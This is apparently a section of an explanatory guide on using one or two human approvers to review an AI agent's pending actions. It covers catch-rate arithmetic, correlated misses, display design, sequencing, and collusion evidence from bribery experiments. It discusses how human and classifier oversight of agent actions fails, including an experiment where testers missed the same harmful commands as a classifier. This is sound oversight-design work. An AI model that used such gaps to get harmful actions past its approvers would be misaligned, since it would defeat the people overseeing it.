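An approver with catch rate *c*₁ misses a share 1 − *c*₁ of harmful actions. Suppose a second approver has catch rate *c*₂, either person can block the action, and one person's misses have no connection with the other's. Together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)

Two people who each caught 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would together catch 25.4% (1 − 0.864 × 0.864) and still approve about three-quarters. If one person caught 13.6% and the other 60%, together they would catch 65.4% (1 − 0.864 × 0.4), only 5.4 percentage points more than the stronger approver alone.

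The 60% figure is invented. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the catch rates of requesters, managers, owners and queue reviewers on the same pending actions. Yan instead compared approving every action with automated review and standing rules. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of displaying an agent's steps, and found that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

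Hossain and colleagues varied what the approver saw. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 actions each, half of them harmful, and gave each volunteer one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
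| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, but the catch rate rose from 45% with the first display to about 76% with the last. By the formula, two people who each saw only the short description would together catch about 70% at best, and would take about as long in total as one person with the fullest display. A company considering a second approver should first find out whether it could give the existing one better information.

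The value of a second approver also depends on the cost of a mistake. For the merge with an expected repair cost of €400, an approver who catches 60% of harmful merges reduces that cost to €160, and a second, independent approver with the same catch rate reduces it to €64. The second approver saves €96, well over the cost of 20 minutes' work. For a €40 refund with a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, the expected loss is only 80 cents, so a second approver could save at most that much.

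Sometimes a company needs two approvers whatever the arithmetic, because no single person has authority over everything the action affects.

### Why two people miss the same things

Approvers who rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes. If two people read "Merge 4,200 duplicate customer records" and neither sees the figure 310, the second has no better chance of finding the unpaid invoices than the first. In the example where the stronger approver catches 60% of harmful actions, adding a weaker approver who notices only dangers the stronger one would also notice leaves the pair's catch rate at 60%, not 65.4%.

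In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 breast screening examinations in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without seeing each other's opinion. Doctors eventually diagnosed 866 cancers in these women, including those that appeared between screenings. The first reader had found 616 of them (71%), and the second found another 82, bringing the total to 81%. If each reader had found 71% and their misses had been statistically independent, together they would have found about 92%.

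Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the images, in which case no number of readers would have found them. Similarly, a second approver can't catch a problem if the request leaves out the fact that would reveal it. The second reader also increased the number of women without cancer who were called back, from 2,312 to 2,842. A company that lets either approver block an action should expect them to refuse more harmless actions.

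Approvers may also rely on each other. Suppose the owner reads less carefully because the requester has already approved, and the owner's catch rate falls from 60% to 50%. If the requester catches 13.6%, the pair catches 56.8%, less than the 60% the owner would catch alone.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes an experiment in which people checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better. A company with two approvers should therefore test each one separately and tell them it is doing so.

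### Asking each person a different question

The software can reduce this overlap by asking the requester to confirm the intention and the owner to judge the effect, much as GitHub's rule for Copilot allows. For the merge, it could ask the marketing employee, "Did you want to remove duplicates from the whole database or only from the mailing list?" and the head of customer data, "Is it safe to merge the 310 records with unpaid invoices?"

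Suppose that 40 of every 100 harmful actions come from misunderstanding the requester and 60 from side effects. The requester catches half of the misunderstandings but no side effects, and the owner catches 60% of the side effects but no misunderstandings. The requester therefore blocks 20 of the 100 actions and the owner blocks another 36, for a total of 56. The formula for independent approvers would predict only 49. The pair does better because each person catches a kind of problem that the other misses.

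The figures are invented, and real approvers' knowledge would overlap more. Neither question covers whether the mailing is worth the money, which is still for the manager to decide.

### In sequence or at once?

If the software asks two people at once, the wait is as long as the slower answer. If it asks one after the other, the waits add up. If two owners each take two hours to answer, the total wait would be two hours when they are asked together and four when they are asked in sequence.

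Asking the requester first adds little delay, because an employee who is already using the agent might answer in a minute. The owner also never has to read a request that the employee withdraws. For the merge, it therefore makes sense to ask the marketing employee first, then both owners at the same time.

The company must also decide whether one approver can see the other's answer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined this using data on 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back after her first screening, the second agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. But when the first reader saw no reason for further tests, the second called back about 2.3% of women either way.

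An approver who sees that somebody else has approved is more like the second reader after an all-clear, so this result is mildly reassuring. Cooper and colleagues also found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. But most screening centres used only one of the two methods, so other differences between centres may have affected the results.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this in a laboratory, where people searched images for a rare letter. Second searchers who saw marks supposedly left by a partner spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first searchers spent 8.9. In the last part of the experiment, the marks stopped appearing although nine letters were still to be found. Pairs found 67% of these letters and people working alone found 36%. In a separate experiment where second searchers saw no marks,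 pairs found 70%, so hiding the marks seems to have made little difference.

Those participants had no other tasks. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people did, and the second checkers checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. Approvers usually have other work, so it seems safer to hide each owner's answer until both have replied. The owners still need to know what the requester wanted, but not whether the requester thinks the merge is safe.

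### When two approvers agree to do the wrong thing

Companies also use two approvers to prevent fraud and bribery, a rule often called the four-eyes principle. Laboratory tests of it have had mixed results.

In Schikora's (2011) *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 192 participants played a bribery game over ten rounds. A briber could send money to an official, who could keep it and return a favour that cost other people more than the briber and official gained. With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two officials who decided together, 47% succeeded if each received the full bribe and 42% if they shared it.

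Either official could veto the deal. If each had independently agreed a quarter of the time, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded. But officials who disagreed learned each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Among pairs who initially disagreed about returning the favour, the corrupt deal succeeded 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with shared ones. Most messages were about how to keep receiving bribes, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

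Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, studied the effect of conversation more directly. The evidence is fairly weak, because this was a student's seminar paper whose 177 participants received snacks instead of money. Officials who couldn't talk each accepted about half the bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. When they could chat first, each was hardly more willing to accept, but both accepted in 41% of cases.

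In one version of the experiment in *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people on the briber's side had to agree to offer a bribe. Requiring a second person did reduce bribes when people played the game repeatedly, but it made no difference when they played once. According to Horten, these pairs could not communicate.

Both officials in Schikora's game profited from the bribe, whereas a finance reviewer gets no share of a salesperson's commission on a €9,000 credit. Real approvers can also lose their jobs for colluding. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often colleagues would collude, but they support choosing a second approver who gains nothing from the action.

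They also suggest a rule for disagreements. Approvers need to be able to ask each other factual questions, such as what the customer's contract allows, but the software should record each approver's decision before they discuss whether to approve. A refusal should stand unless somebody changes the action or supplies new evidence. Otherwise, the salesperson's colleague could talk the finance reviewer out of a veto, as many of Schikora's officials did to each other.
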